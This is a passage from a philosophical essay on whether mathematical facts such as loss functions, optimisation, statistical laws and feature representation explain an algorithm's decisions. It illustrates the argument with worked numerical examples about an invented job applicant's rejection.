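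So three claims that each look plausible are inconsistent: that some explanations of natural facts are distinctively mathematical, that mathematical explanations have no direction, and that explanations of natural facts do have one. Lange can try to account for the direction by limiting which facts an explanation may use. They must be more necessary than ordinary causal laws, or be facts that we take, in asking the question, to be part of what the task or arrangement is. The layout of the bridges is part of what it is to attempt that walk, but Marta's success does not seem to be part of what it is for a town to have its bridges. Craver and Povich reply that we can always build the extra fact into the question. For example, we can ask why the shoelace that Terry untied contained no trefoil, a simple knot that nobody can undo without cutting the string. The untying is then part of what we are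 asking about. Lange later published a reply, but *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* objects that his notion of what we take to be part of the task or arrangement is still too obscure to block the reversals.

Jansson and Saatsi look for the direction of explanation in the dependence between the facts. If we fix the number of strawberries at 23, we also fix that nobody can share them evenly among three. But if we fix only that nobody can share them evenly, the number could be 22, 23, 25 or any other number that three doesn't divide. Buijsman reports that Lange has answered this too, by describing the outcome in more detail. If each of the three children got seven strawberries and two were left over, there were 3 × 7 + 2 = 23, so we can also infer the number from the outcome.

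Craver and Povich think the direction of explanation comes from facts about the world. The children's portions come out of Mary's pile, and the layout of a town limits the walks people can take in it. They suggest that causal and mathematical explanation are best seen as two aspects of most scientific explanations, not rival kinds. This doesn't seem to me to defeat Lange, however, because the arithmetic still rules out equal shares, and facts about the world only determine whether the shares or the pile needs explaining.

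### A test

Craver and Povich also describe a way to make causal explanations look mathematical. Suppose a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If we take for granted the flagpole's height, the sun's angle, and that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left in the explanation. Yet this is a standard example of a causal explanation. In *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation*, Povich therefore requires any theory to accept the trefoil knot case as a mathematical explanation and to reject the flagpole case.

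The cases so far suggest a test that does this.

1. State exactly which fact needs explaining and what the question takes for granted. It can take for granted whatever defines the object or task, but not the process that leads from there to the outcome.
2. Keep those things fixed and imagine different materials, forces and laws of nature. If the outcome could then have been different, the mathematics is describing causes. If it could not, the mathematics helps to explain the outcome.
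3. Look for a change in the facts cited that would have changed the outcome. If there isn't one, the argument provides evidence and not an explanation.

| Fact | With different causes | Role of the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can share 23 strawberries evenly among three children | Still true if the strawberries are iron | Explanatory |
| Nobody can cross each Königsberg bridge exactly once | Still true if the bridges are glass | Explanatory |
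| The ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow | False if light travels in curves | Descriptive |
| Halley's comet takes 75 years to go round | False under a different law of gravity | Descriptive |
| Cicadas have prime life cycles | Possibly false if predators had mattered less | Descriptive |

The third step rules out the reversals, because the bridges would have been in the same places if Marta had stayed at home. The second step rules out the flagpole, because a pole would still cast a shadow if light travelled in curves, though the shadow would have a different length. Someone could restrict the question to shadows made by straight rays, and then the mathematics would pass. That seems harmless, because the question is then about triangles.

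Saatsi could accept the test's results without believing that numbers exist or that necessity makes the strawberry explanation a good one. Using the test also means accepting part of Craver and Povich's argument, because we use our knowledge of the world, not mathematics, to decide that Marta's walk doesn't change the bridges.

### The learned function as a mathematical object

Buijsman argues that explanations of machine-learning outputs are like the strawberry example, where mathematics explains, and not like the comet example, where it only describes. One of his reasons is that textbooks define these systems mathematically, as functions fitted to data. When people ask for an explanation, they want to know how the function behaves. Some explanation tools use the function directly. For example, one method for images highlights the pixels where the function is steepest, which are those where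 a small change would alter the output most.

His other reason applies to software in general. The same program can run on many machines, so it cannot be identical to what happens inside any one of them. A machine can also run a program incorrectly, which would make no sense if the program were whatever the machine did. Buijsman follows philosophers who regard a program as an abstract artefact, a specification that people create for a purpose and physical machines carry out. He accepts that causes operate in the company's server, but he thinks we cannot, strictly speaking, talk about causes within the machine-learning system itself.

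An invented example shows how this applies to Nora. Suppose the company's learned function were far simpler than a neural network, and predicted how many years a person would stay as

f(t) = 1 + 0.5t

where t is the average length of the person's earlier jobs in years. The company interviews anyone with a predicted stay of at least three years. Nora's average is two years, so her score is 2. Aron's average is five years, so his is 3.5. The explanation of Nora's low score has the same two parts as the explanation of the mother's failure. There is an empirical fact, that her average is two years, and a mathematical one, that 1 + 0.5 × 2 is less than 3.

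The explanation passes the test. The question presupposes that the company uses this function and this cutoff. The score would be the same on a different chip or in a different programming language, and clerks calculating by hand would also get 2. A change in the cited facts would have changed the outcome, because an average of four years would have reached the cutoff. Real computers round their results, though, and do not all round in the same way, so a score extremely close to the cutoff could depend on the machine.

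The fact that Nora did not get an interview does not pass this test, because a recruiter might have ignored the score, or the invitation might have gone to the wrong address. Her rejection is like the cicadas' life cycles, where the mathematics is one part of a causal explanation. Buijsman's argument is convincing about outputs, but it does not extend to rejections, which also depend on what happens after the output.

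### Dependence without causes

Buijsman uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different, to explain how Nora's score can depend on her short stays even if the function contains no causes. He adapts the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which we explain an outcome by showing how it would change if someone intervened on the things it depends on. For Woodward, an intervention must change the chosen variable, override whatever normally sets it, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of other influences on the outcome. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from these conditions and finds that changes to a machine-learning system can still meet them. For example, we can change Nora's average stay from two years to five, leave the rest of her entries alone, and see what the function returns.

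The conditions are harder to meet in life than in the function. If Nora had stayed longer in every job, she would probably have had fewer jobs, and the company might have been counting the number of jobs too.

Kuorikoski's worry about truth conditions has less force here than in pure mathematics. Buijsman mentions a proposal to interpret mathematical counterfactuals using impossible worlds, in which, say, 2 + 2 is 5. But Nora's average could have been five years, and the function already has a value for that input, which anyone can find by running the program. The worry would return if someone asked what would have happened had 1 + 0.5 × 2 equalled 3, but applicants don't need to know that.

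Buijsman also notes that the learned function depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure, and that few technical tools trace this dependence. Räz would class an explanation based on it as a different type, because the model and the optimisation together explain the whole function, whereas the trained model alone can explain one output.

### Which way the dependence runs

Craver and Povich's objection applies here too. We can rearrange the equation for Nora's score to give t = 2 × (score − 1), and work out from a score of 2 that her average was two years. Similarly, Buijsman points out that outsiders can often work out what data a company used to train a real system, even without full access to the system. Nobody would conclude that Nora's score explains her employment history, or that a company's algorithm explains its old personnel records. But if explanation is a matter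 of counterfactual dependence, and the dependence holds in both directions, it isn't obvious why these explanations are wrong.

Jansson and Saatsi would answer that many different CVs produce the same score. This fails for the invented function, where each average has its own score, and it doesn't help much with more complicated functions either. Some tools find the smallest change to an application that would produce a given result. Buijsman says they return a single answer once someone has specified how to measure the size of a change. We can then say precisely how Nora's CV would have differed if her score had been higher.

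Buijsman's own answer is that programs have an order, and an explanation has to follow it. The company needs the data before it can train the algorithm, and Nora's features before it can calculate her score. Within the program, the values in the first line cannot depend on the values in the last. If an engineer overwrote Nora's average with 5 during the run, her score would change, but overwriting her score with 3.5 would not change her CV.

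This gives the right results, but it makes the explanations less purely mathematical than Buijsman's title suggests. The order matters because a machine has to carry out the earlier steps first, and Buijsman himself says that we can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run the program. Craver and Povich could reasonably claim that this supports their view. The mathematics determines Nora's score given her features, but the reason to treat the score as the thing to explain comes from outside the mathematics.

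Buijsman also concedes that his answer does not cover everything. Some explanations in machine learning are explanations by constraint, like the one for the double pendulum, and involve no sequence of steps. One example is a theorem that shows why an algorithm that is fair by one common statistical measure usually cannot be fair by certain others. Another concerns why very large neural networks do well on new cases, even though they have enough adjustable weights to memorise their training data. One theory is that during training the network first stores more and more information about its inputs, then discards whatever does not help it to predict. Buijsman reads this as a constraint, because any method of prediction has to trade compression against accuracy. He accepts that different non-causal explanations may get their direction from different sources.

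Räz is more cautious about such theoretical results. In 2024 he wrote that there was still no satisfactory answer to the puzzle about large networks. He also warns that some theorems explain only how something is possible. For example, one theorem states that neural networks of a certain kind can approximate any continuous function on a suitable range as closely as one likes. This explains why a network could in principle have learned a good rule for hiring, but it does not show that the company's training would find one, because the proof does not use the procedure engineers use in practice.

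### The causal readings

Other philosophers have treated these systems as entirely causal. Buijsman quotes Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher on an algorithm that examines mammograms. They describe feeding the image into the network and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between layers as causal interactions. They then apply four standard theories of scientific explanation to the algorithm, including Hempel's. Watson and Floridi instead use the framework of causal interventions from Woodward and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Buijsman had used that framework himself in 2022.

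Some of this disagreement disappears once we say which fact we are explaining. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher describe what happens when a particular machine processes a particular image, which is undoubtedly a causal process. Buijsman describes the function the machine computes. If the machine works properly, the two descriptions agree about what the output would have been for any other input, and an interventionist such as Watson or Floridi would give Nora the same advice as Buijsman.

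The mathematical and causal explanations differ when the machine malfunctions. Suppose a server fault changed Nora's average from five years to two. The function would have given her 3.5, so the fault explains her low score. If the company explained her rejection from the function alone, its explanation would be false, even if it described the function accurately. Buijsman thinks the need to add "no bugs, no malfunctions" shows that we should not speak of causes in the system. It could equally be a reason to keep the causal reading available for Nora, since she was rejected by an actual machine rather than a specification.

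Räz would not expect philosophy of science to settle the matter, because none of the many theories of scientific and mathematical explanation is generally accepted. He concludes that the variety of explanations in science does not show that explanations in machine learning must be equally varied, since machine learning is not the same as science. He also concludes that showing that an explanation of an algorithm fits one of the philosophers' theories does not show that it is a good explanation. Some arguments that fit Hempel's theory perfectly are poor explanations, as the flagpole example shows.

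This warning applies to Buijsman and Kasirzadeh as much as to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher. The resemblance between Nora's score and the strawberries supports the claim that mathematics plays an explanatory role, but it does not show that a mathematical account of the score would be a good explanation for her or anyone else. Räz thinks a good explanation must be grounded in fact and people must be able to grasp it, at least with training or guidance, and that these two demands are in tension. He says a complete account of how an output was produced, with the full model, training process and data, would not be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it.

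### If Buijsman is right

Suppose the company tells Nora that her tenure was too short, which is the kind of explanation minimalists recommend. The sentence contains no mathematics, but "too short" is relative to a cutoff. In the invented example, it means that 1 + 0.5t is less than 3, so t is less than four years. If the company had set the cutoff at two years, Nora's two years would have been enough for an interview. If Buijsman is right, the sentence explains her score by this mathematical dependence, even if no one writes down the function.

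A minimalist therefore cannot defend the short explanation by saying that it gives causes while the maximalist gives only mathematics, because both give mathematics at the level of the score. Saatsi's view that the dependence explains and the mathematics only helps us to see it also gives the minimalist no reason to mention Nora's tenure and leave out the training. That view applies to the function's dependence on its training as well as to the score's dependence on her tenure.

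This helps maximalists less than they might hope, because if the short explanation is already mathematical, they cannot argue that it is incomplete for lacking mathematics. They have to show that particular further facts, such as the choice of loss function, made a difference to the outcome that her tenure alone does not account for.

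## Loss functions, optimisation and statistical laws as explanations

Kasirzadeh gives four main examples to show that statistics and optimisation belong in a full explanation of an algorithm's outputs: the law of large numbers in insurance, the loss function in Nora's case, the proof behind a training procedure called backpropagation, and the optimisation software that draws up nurses' rosters. She treats them as much the same, but some support her claim far more than others.

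One test of each example is whether it involves a difference-maker, a factor whose change would have changed the outcome, other things held fixed. Nora's short stays were a difference-maker in the invented example where her score was 1 + 0.5t, because longer stays would have got her an interview. Kasirzadeh (2021) reasons similarly when she writes that with another loss function "a different algorithmic output could be produced". But "could" is weaker than the "would" that the test requires. Almost any change to a complicated procedure could alter somebody's score, and this does not show that it would have altered Nora's.

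Nobody can change a theorem, so the test needs adapting for mathematical facts. The natural way is to vary the conditions the theorem is about, just as one varies the number of strawberries rather than the arithmetic.

### The law of large numbers

Insurers cannot know which customers will claim, so they set premiums from the past claims of a population. The law of large numbers states that the average of many independent draws from the same distribution tends to be close to the expected value. Kasirzadeh uses this law to explain why a large pool of policyholders is less likely to fail than a small one.

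Suppose each of an insurer's customers has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000 in a given year. The expected claim is $100 per customer, and the insurer charges $120. With 100 customers, it collects $12,000, which covers one claim but not two, and the chance of two or more claims is about 26 percent. With 10,000 customers, it collects $1.2 million, which covers 120 claims, and the chance of more than 120 is about 2 percent.

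The size of the pool is therefore a difference-maker for the insurer's survival, and the mathematics explains why. The independence of the losses is also a difference-maker, because recruiting more customers hardly helps if they all live on the same flood plain.

The law does much less to explain why a particular customer pays $120. A larger pool might let the insurer trim its margin, but most of the premium comes from the 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 loss, which is a fact about the group the insurer has put her in. Kasirzadeh concedes something like this when she says that the law holds for large bodies of data and not for single individuals, and that it is a hard question why a high probability should justify a decision about one person.

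She nevertheless extends the example to single cases, such as a tumour that an algorithm classifies as malignant because it resembles malignant tumours in a sample. The resemblance is a difference-maker for the classification. The law of large numbers explains why a large sample is usually a good guide to other tumours, which is a reason to trust the classification. But the algorithm would classify this tumour the same way even if the sample were misleading.

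### Two ways to count an error

The loss function is a better example. Suppose five past employees had the same features as Nora, and stayed for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years. Because their features are identical, the algorithm has to make the same prediction for all six people. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, which is 4 years. If it minimises the absolute error, which is the size of each miss, the best prediction is the median, which is 2 years.

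| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 102 | 12 |
| 4 years | 82 | 16 |

The employee who stayed for 12 years causes the disagreement. A prediction of 2 years misses that person's stay by 10 years, which adds 100 to the sum of squared errors but only 10 to the sum of absolute errors. If the company interviews anyone with a predicted stay of at least three years, Nora gets an interview under squared error and a rejection under absolute error. Her CV, the training data and the target variable are the same in both cases, so the loss function is a difference-maker.

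Suppose the fifth employee had stayed for 2 years instead of 12. The mean and the median would both be 2, and the company would reject Nora whichever loss function it used. Whether the choice of loss function "partially determines why Nora is rejected", as Kasirzadeh writes, therefore depends on the data. To find out, someone has to retrain the algorithm with a plausible alternative and see whether the decision changes. Leaving out the 1/n in the mean squared error, or doubling every error score, would never change which prediction is best.

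A maximalist might object that the loss function helped to produce Nora's score even if another would have produced the same one, just as a brick breaks a window even if a second brick was right behind it. This well-known problem for tests of this kind is a good reason to say that the company's minimising of errors was part of what happened, but not that Nora lost because the company chose absolute error rather than squared error. If she asks about that choice, the correct answer is that it made no difference.

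Statistical assumptions can matter in the same way, because a loss function often corresponds to one. Minimising squared error amounts to finding the most probable prediction, assuming that people's actual stays scatter around it in a Gaussian bell curve. Minimising absolute error amounts to assuming a distribution with a sharper peak and fatter tails, in which a 12-year stay is less surprising.

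Kasirzadeh also counts the central limit theorem as explanatory. It states, roughly, that the sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, so it can give a company a reason to assume one. But the assumption affects Nora's score whether or not the theorem supports it. If the company assumed a bell curve only because its software did so by default, the theorem played no part in producing her result.

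### The proof behind backpropagation

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate the gradient. Kasirzadeh points out that its four equations can be proved using the chain rule of calculus. She takes this proof as a reason to trust the procedure, and concludes that the facts that warrant an output also partly explain it.

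A tiny network shows why this does not follow. It multiplies an input of 2 by a first weight of 1, then by a second weight of 0.5, and so predicts 1. The correct answer is 3, so the squared error is 4. By the chain rule, the effect of the first weight on the loss is the product of three rates:

- the loss changes by −4 per unit of the prediction;
- the prediction changes by 0.5 per unit of the intermediate value;
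- the intermediate value changes by 2 per unit of the first weight.

Backpropagation starts at the output, so it multiplies −4 by 0.5 to get −2, then by 2 to get −4. Another exact method, forward-mode differentiation, starts at the input, so it multiplies 2 by 0.5 to get 1, then by −4 to get −4. The order of multiplication does not affect the product. If the company had used forward-mode differentiation, training would have taken the same steps and, apart from rounding, produced the same learned function and the same score for Nora.

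The proof justifies the procedure by showing that the engineers have the right gradient, but it doesn't explain the outcome. A bug that produced a wrong gradient might well have changed Nora's score, but then the bug would explain the score.

The proof also guarantees less than Kasirzadeh claims. She says it shows that the equations enable an algorithm to learn with high accuracy, but a network can follow correct gradients to a useless function if the data are poor. Correct gradients do not ensure that training finds the lowest possible loss either. As Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, nobody can guarantee that a method using only local information, such as gradient descent, will bring a neural network to a unique best solution.

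Backpropagation does help to explain how the company could afford to train a large network at all. Forward-mode differentiation needs a separate pass through the network for each weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million passes, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one back. If Nora wants to know why an algorithm, rather than last year's recruiter, judged her, the cost of training may be part of the answer.

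### A nurse's hours

Linear programming finds the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums. Kasirzadeh says that the optimisation used to produce a hospital's roster partly explains the result, and mentions the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs.

Suppose a ward needs 100 hours of nursing. Nurse A costs 30 an hour and can work at most 60 hours, while nurse B costs 40 an hour. If a and b are their hours, the hospital wants to

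minimise 30a + 40b, where a + b = 100, 0 ≤ a ≤ 60 and b ≥ 0.

Since A is cheaper, the best plan gives A all 60 hours and B the other 40, at a cost of 3,400. Every correct solver finds this roster, and a manager could work it out by hand. If B asks why the hospital offered only 40 hours, the answer is that A can work 60. If A could work 61, B would get 39. The costs also matter, but only because A costs less than B. If A cost 35 an hour instead of 30, the roster would stay the same.

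Now suppose both nurses cost 40 an hour and B can work at most 80 hours. Every roster within the limits now costs 4,000, and A can work anything from 20 to 60 hours. The simplex method moves between the corners of the set of permitted plans, so it gives A either 20 hours or 60, depending on details such as where it starts. An interior-point method, which approaches a solution through the middle of the set, will usually stop somewhere in between. If B asks why the roster has her working 80 hours and not 40, the explanation has to mention the solver, because both rosters are within the limits and cost the same.

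So the simplex method helps to explain nurse B's hours when the two nurses cost the same, but not when nurse A is cheaper. In her 2021 paper, Kasirzadeh discusses the roster alongside the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, where a stability system that relied heavily on one faulty sensor kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. The system's design was a difference-maker in the crash, but this looks like an ordinary causal explanation and doesn't seem to need any distinctively mathematical fact.

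### Optimal flies and birds

Kasirzadeh also appeals to biology, where researchers often explain a trait by showing that it is optimal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, discusses the biologist G. A. Parker's model of dung flies, which copulate for 36 minutes on average. A male spends another 156 minutes per cycle searching for females and guarding them. Copulating for longer fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but delays the next search. If c is the copulation time and E(c) the number of eggs fertilised, the best strategy maximises

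E(c) / (156 + c).

From his measurements, Parker calculated a best time of 41 minutes, fairly close to what the flies do.

Rice stresses that showing a strategy to be the best available doesn't explain why animals follow it. The explanation also needs a reason to expect the population to reach the optimum, for example that natural selection favours a higher rate of fertilisation and nothing else interferes. Wakil and Justus (2017) argue in *Mathematical Explanation and the Biological Optimality Fallacy* that popular explanations of the cicadas' prime life cycles and of hexagonal honeycombs wrongly assume that mathematical optimality drove selection for these traits. *Explanation in Biology* separates the mathematical question of why a trait is optimal from the causal question of why the species has it, as Lange does for the cicadas. A hospital can answer the causal question more easily than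 a biologist, because it bought the software to find the cheapest roster and follows the result.

Rice thinks that if many different histories would have led to the same optimum, an explanation is often better without the actual history. Leaving it out shows that the history didn't matter and draws attention to the limits and trade-offs that did. Likewise, when A is cheaper than B, an explanation of the roster is often better without the steps the solver took to reach it.

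Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, draws a similar lesson from birds, which lay more eggs per clutch the further they live from the equator. Far from the equator, scarce winter food keeps populations small, and there is plenty of food for the chicks in summer. These conditions explain the pattern without any information about the birds' genes, and Potochnik thinks adding the genetics would only obscure it. She allows a biologist to leave out a cause if including it would barely change the probability of the outcome. By that standard, B's hospital can leave the solver out of its explanation when A is cheaper, but not when the two nurses cost the same.

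Kasirzadeh cites Potochnik and Rice in support of including optimality facts, and both do think that such facts can explain. But Potochnik rejects what she calls "maximal inclusion", the policy of putting every available cause into an explanation, so a minimalist could cite her at least as fairly. Potochnik and Rice disagree about whether optimality explanations are causal. Potochnik thinks they pick out one cause, natural selection, while Rice thinks models that assume infinite populations and perfect inheritance don't represent the causes accurately enough to give causal explanations. On either view, a biologist can leave out the path evolution took if all the likely paths lead to the same outcome.

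### Networks with many good solutions

Training a neural network is usually more like the roster with equal costs. Pascanu and colleagues contrast it with convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl and the choice of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, affects only how quickly training reaches the bottom. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimisers can lead to different ones. In one demonstration, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. All of them got worse at the earlier digits as they learned new ones, but the decline was much sharper with the Adam optimiser than with Shampoo.

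*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that two other optimisers produced clearly separate sets of weights. This is weaker evidence about outcomes because networks with different weights can compute the same function.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions themselves in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained four kinds of network with three optimisers to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate, and tested them on 564,795 new observations. To isolate the effect of the optimiser, they also trained networks from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimiser did. The networks' predictions differed by 5 to 17 percent of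 the typical forecast error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent. Investors who used the forecasts to choose shares would have traded much more with some networks than with others, for similar returns relative to risk.

Share prices are very noisy, and simple linear models did about as well as the networks, so many equally good functions may be unusually easy to find in this setting. But how long somebody will stay in a job is probably also noisy. If the company had several equally accurate networks to choose from, some might have given Nora an interview.

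This limits the comparison with biology. Rice left out the history because other histories would have led to the same result, but for neural networks they often don't. That supports the maximalist, since the choice of optimiser can be a difference-maker even when it barely changes the overall accuracy.

It also means the maximalist must include some unimpressive facts. Cortesi and colleagues found that merely repeating training with new random starting weights and a new data order changed the predictions. For the simplest kind of network, two runs with Adam were typically 0.040 apart on the study's scale, compared with 0.054 for a run with Adam and one with the optimiser Muon. If Nora's score was close to the cutoff, the full explanation of her rejection might therefore include a random number. Nobody could offer that number as a reason for rejecting her, but she would surely want to know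 that a random number was involved.

### Error rates in two groups

Mathematics can also explain patterns that no choice of optimiser would remove. Suppose a lender refuses anyone its algorithm expects to default. Four measures are relevant here:

- the base rate, p: the share of a group who would default;
- precision: the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted;
- the miss rate: the share of those who would default whom the lender approves;
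- the false-positive rate: the share of those who would repay whom the lender refuses.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they are related by

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups, but the base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. The false-positive rates must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the second. Counting 1,000 applicants from each group gives the same result.

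| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A creditworthy applicant from the group with more defaults is four times as likely to be refused as one from the other group. If precision and miss rates stay equal across the groups, the lender can close this gap only by approving everyone who would repay. Both groups' false-positive rates would then be zero, even if the lender still approved some people who would default. A perfect algorithm would also approve everyone who would repay, so its false-positive rates would be equal whatever the base rates, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes.

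Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both could be right because the groups reoffended at different rates: 51 percent for black defendants in the data and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The miss rates also differed, which widened the gap.

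A companion theorem applies to scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers risk scores that are calibrated, so that, for instance, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 default. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of those who would repay and y that of those who would default, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

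(1 − p)x + py = p

must hold for each group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

These are explanations by constraint, as Buijsman says, and the difference in base rates is the difference-maker. But they explain a pattern across groups, not one person's refusal. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid and who belongs to the group with the base rate of 0.5. Another 500 people from her group then apply, all of whom would repay, and the lender approves them all. The group's false-positive rate falls from 0.20 (100 in 500) to 0.10 (100 in 1,000), but the algorithm has not changed and the lender still refuses her. Explaining why the lender refused her requires citing her features, the learned function and the cutoff.

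### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are an even more general constraint on learning. Roughly, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible relationship between features and outcomes, with each given equal weight.

Suppose the company has data on every type of applicant except two, and wants to predict whether each of these would stay or leave. There are four possible combinations of outcomes. An algorithm that predicts both types will stay gets two right if both stay, one right if only one does, and none right if both leave, which averages to one across the four combinations. Any other pair of predictions also averages one. The past data don't favour any pair, because they are consistent with all four combinations.

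The theorems explain why no algorithm is best for every problem, and why an algorithm has to assume something beyond its data to do better than chance on new cases. Some algorithms can still be better than others at hiring, because not every conceivable relationship is equally likely in the real world. People with similar work histories probably tend to stay for similar lengths of time, so an algorithm that assumes this has an advantage. The theorems don't explain Nora's rejection, since they would also hold if the company had hired her. She could cite them against a company that claimed its algorithm merely followed the data. But somebody would have to change the algorithm's assumptions and retrain it to learn whether they kept her from getting an interview.

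## How the chosen representation changes the decision

Some of an algorithm's assumptions come from how people describe cases to it. Kasirzadeh writes that if the company had represented Nora's situation very differently, "we might get a different decision outcome". Her example is a representation that includes things nobody can measure. This kind of change is the hardest to test, because nobody can give the algorithm values for those things. Much smaller changes are easy to test, and some can reverse a decision.

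A company that turns applicants into numbers makes four kinds of choice.

| Choice | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How to write down the same facts | Tenure in years or in months | The information stays the same |
| Which features to include | Whether to use a test score | The algorithm receives more or less information |
| Which target to predict | Length of stay or sales | The algorithm learns to predict something else |
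| What to omit because nobody can measure it | Nora's dignity | The information never reaches the algorithm |

Recording a number as a range discards information, although it looks like a choice of the first kind. Suppose a company sorts tenure into two bands and treats Nora, who has 4 years, like the past employees in her band. The company groups her with people who have 5 years if the bands divide at 3 years, but with people who have 1 year if they divide at 5.

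Changing the units loses no information, since anyone who has worked somewhere for 4 years has worked there for 48 months. It is hard to see how the choice between years and months could matter to Nora.

### Years or months

Suppose the company uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the past employee most similar to the applicant and copies that person's outcome. The company has records of two past employees, A and B, and uses two features, tenure in the last job and a test score out of 100.

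| | Tenure | Test score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 years | 70 | ? |
| A | 5 years | 60 | Stayed |
| B | 1 year | 71 | Left |

If the nearest employee is A, the company hires Nora, and if it is B, the company rejects her. To measure how far apart two people are, the rule takes the difference on each feature, squares it and adds the results. With tenure in years, the squared distances are

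- to A: (4 − 5)² + (70 − 60)² = 1 + 100 = 101;
- to B: (4 − 1)² + (70 − 71)² = 9 + 1 = 10.

B is nearer, so the company rejects Nora. With tenure in months, they are

- to A: (48 − 60)² + (70 − 60)² = 144 + 100 = 244;
- to B: (48 − 12)² + (70 − 71)² = 1,296 + 1 = 1,297.

Now A is nearer, so the company hires her. The facts about all three people are the same as before.

The decision changes because the rule weighs tenure against test scores. When tenure is measured in years, one year counts as much as one point on the test, and when it is measured in months, one year counts as much as 12 points. The decision switches when a year is worth about 3.5 points, so Nora would lose if the company counted in half-years and win if it counted in quarters. The company may never have considered how many points a year of experience is worth.

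When tenure is measured in years, the rule also rejects Nora for scoring too high on the test. If she had scored 65 instead of 70, the squared distances would have been 1 + 25 = 26 to A and 9 + 36 = 45 to B, and the company would have hired her. Any score of 65 or lower, even zero, would have got her the job, while a perfect 100 would not, because B, who left, happened to do well on the test. When tenure is measured in months, every score from 0 to 100 gets her hired. So "you would have got the job with a 65" is a true counterfactual explanation of her rejection, but only because the company counted in years. The unit also affects which feature contributes most to her distance from A. With years it is the test score, and with months it is tenure.

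An engineer would object that a rule like this shouldn't use raw units. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Switching from years to months multiplies both the tenures and their standard deviation by 12, so the choice of unit no longer matters.

But the value of a year now depends on whose records the company holds. With only A and B on file, the standard deviations are 2 years and 5.5 points, so a year is worth 5.5/2 = 2.75 points and the company rejects Nora. Suppose it adds the record of a third employee, C, who had 3 years' tenure and scored 30. C is further from Nora than A or B is, so the rule doesn't copy C's outcome. But C's low score raises the standard deviation of the test scores, which makes a year worth about 10.6 points. A becomes the nearest employee, and the company hires Nora.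 Standardising is still an improvement because it uses some information about the applicants, but it doesn't show how much a year of experience should count.

Categories have no units, but they raise a similar problem. If the company codes degree subjects as 1 for arts, 2 for law and 3 for engineering, the squared distance from arts is 1 to law and 4 to engineering. This coding places law halfway between the other two, which presumably nobody at the company believes. If each subject instead has its own column, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, the squared distance between any two subjects is 2.

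### Invariance under recoding

A decision procedure is invariant under a recoding if it makes the same decisions after someone rewrites all the information about both past employees and new applicants in the new form. A procedure can be invariant under some recodings but not others.

Ordinary least squares predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, using the weights that give the smallest total squared error. Its predictions stay the same when the units of a feature change. If the company measures tenure in months instead of years, dividing the weight on tenure by 12 gives exactly the same predictions. The same sets of predictions are therefore possible in either unit, with the same errors, so the best set is also the same. The argument works for any invertible linear change of the features, such as replacing two test scores with their sum and difference, provided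 only one set of weights gives the smallest error. It does not work if the company replaces tenure with its logarithm, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale is a curve in years.

Ridge regression is a common variant that adds a penalty for large weights, to stop the predictions from following quirks of the data too closely. The penalty removes the invariance. Suppose the company predicts length of stay from tenure alone, and that A stayed 4 years and B stayed 1. Least squares draws a line through these two points and predicts that Nora will stay 3.25 years, whether the company records tenure in years or months. The company then adds a penalty of 8 times the square of the weight on tenure. In years, the penalty halves the weight, from 0.75 to 0.375, and the prediction falls to about 2.9 years. In months, the original weight is a twelfth as large, so the penalty barely changes it and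 the prediction is about 3.2 years. With the three-year cutoff, Nora gets an interview only if the company records tenure in months.

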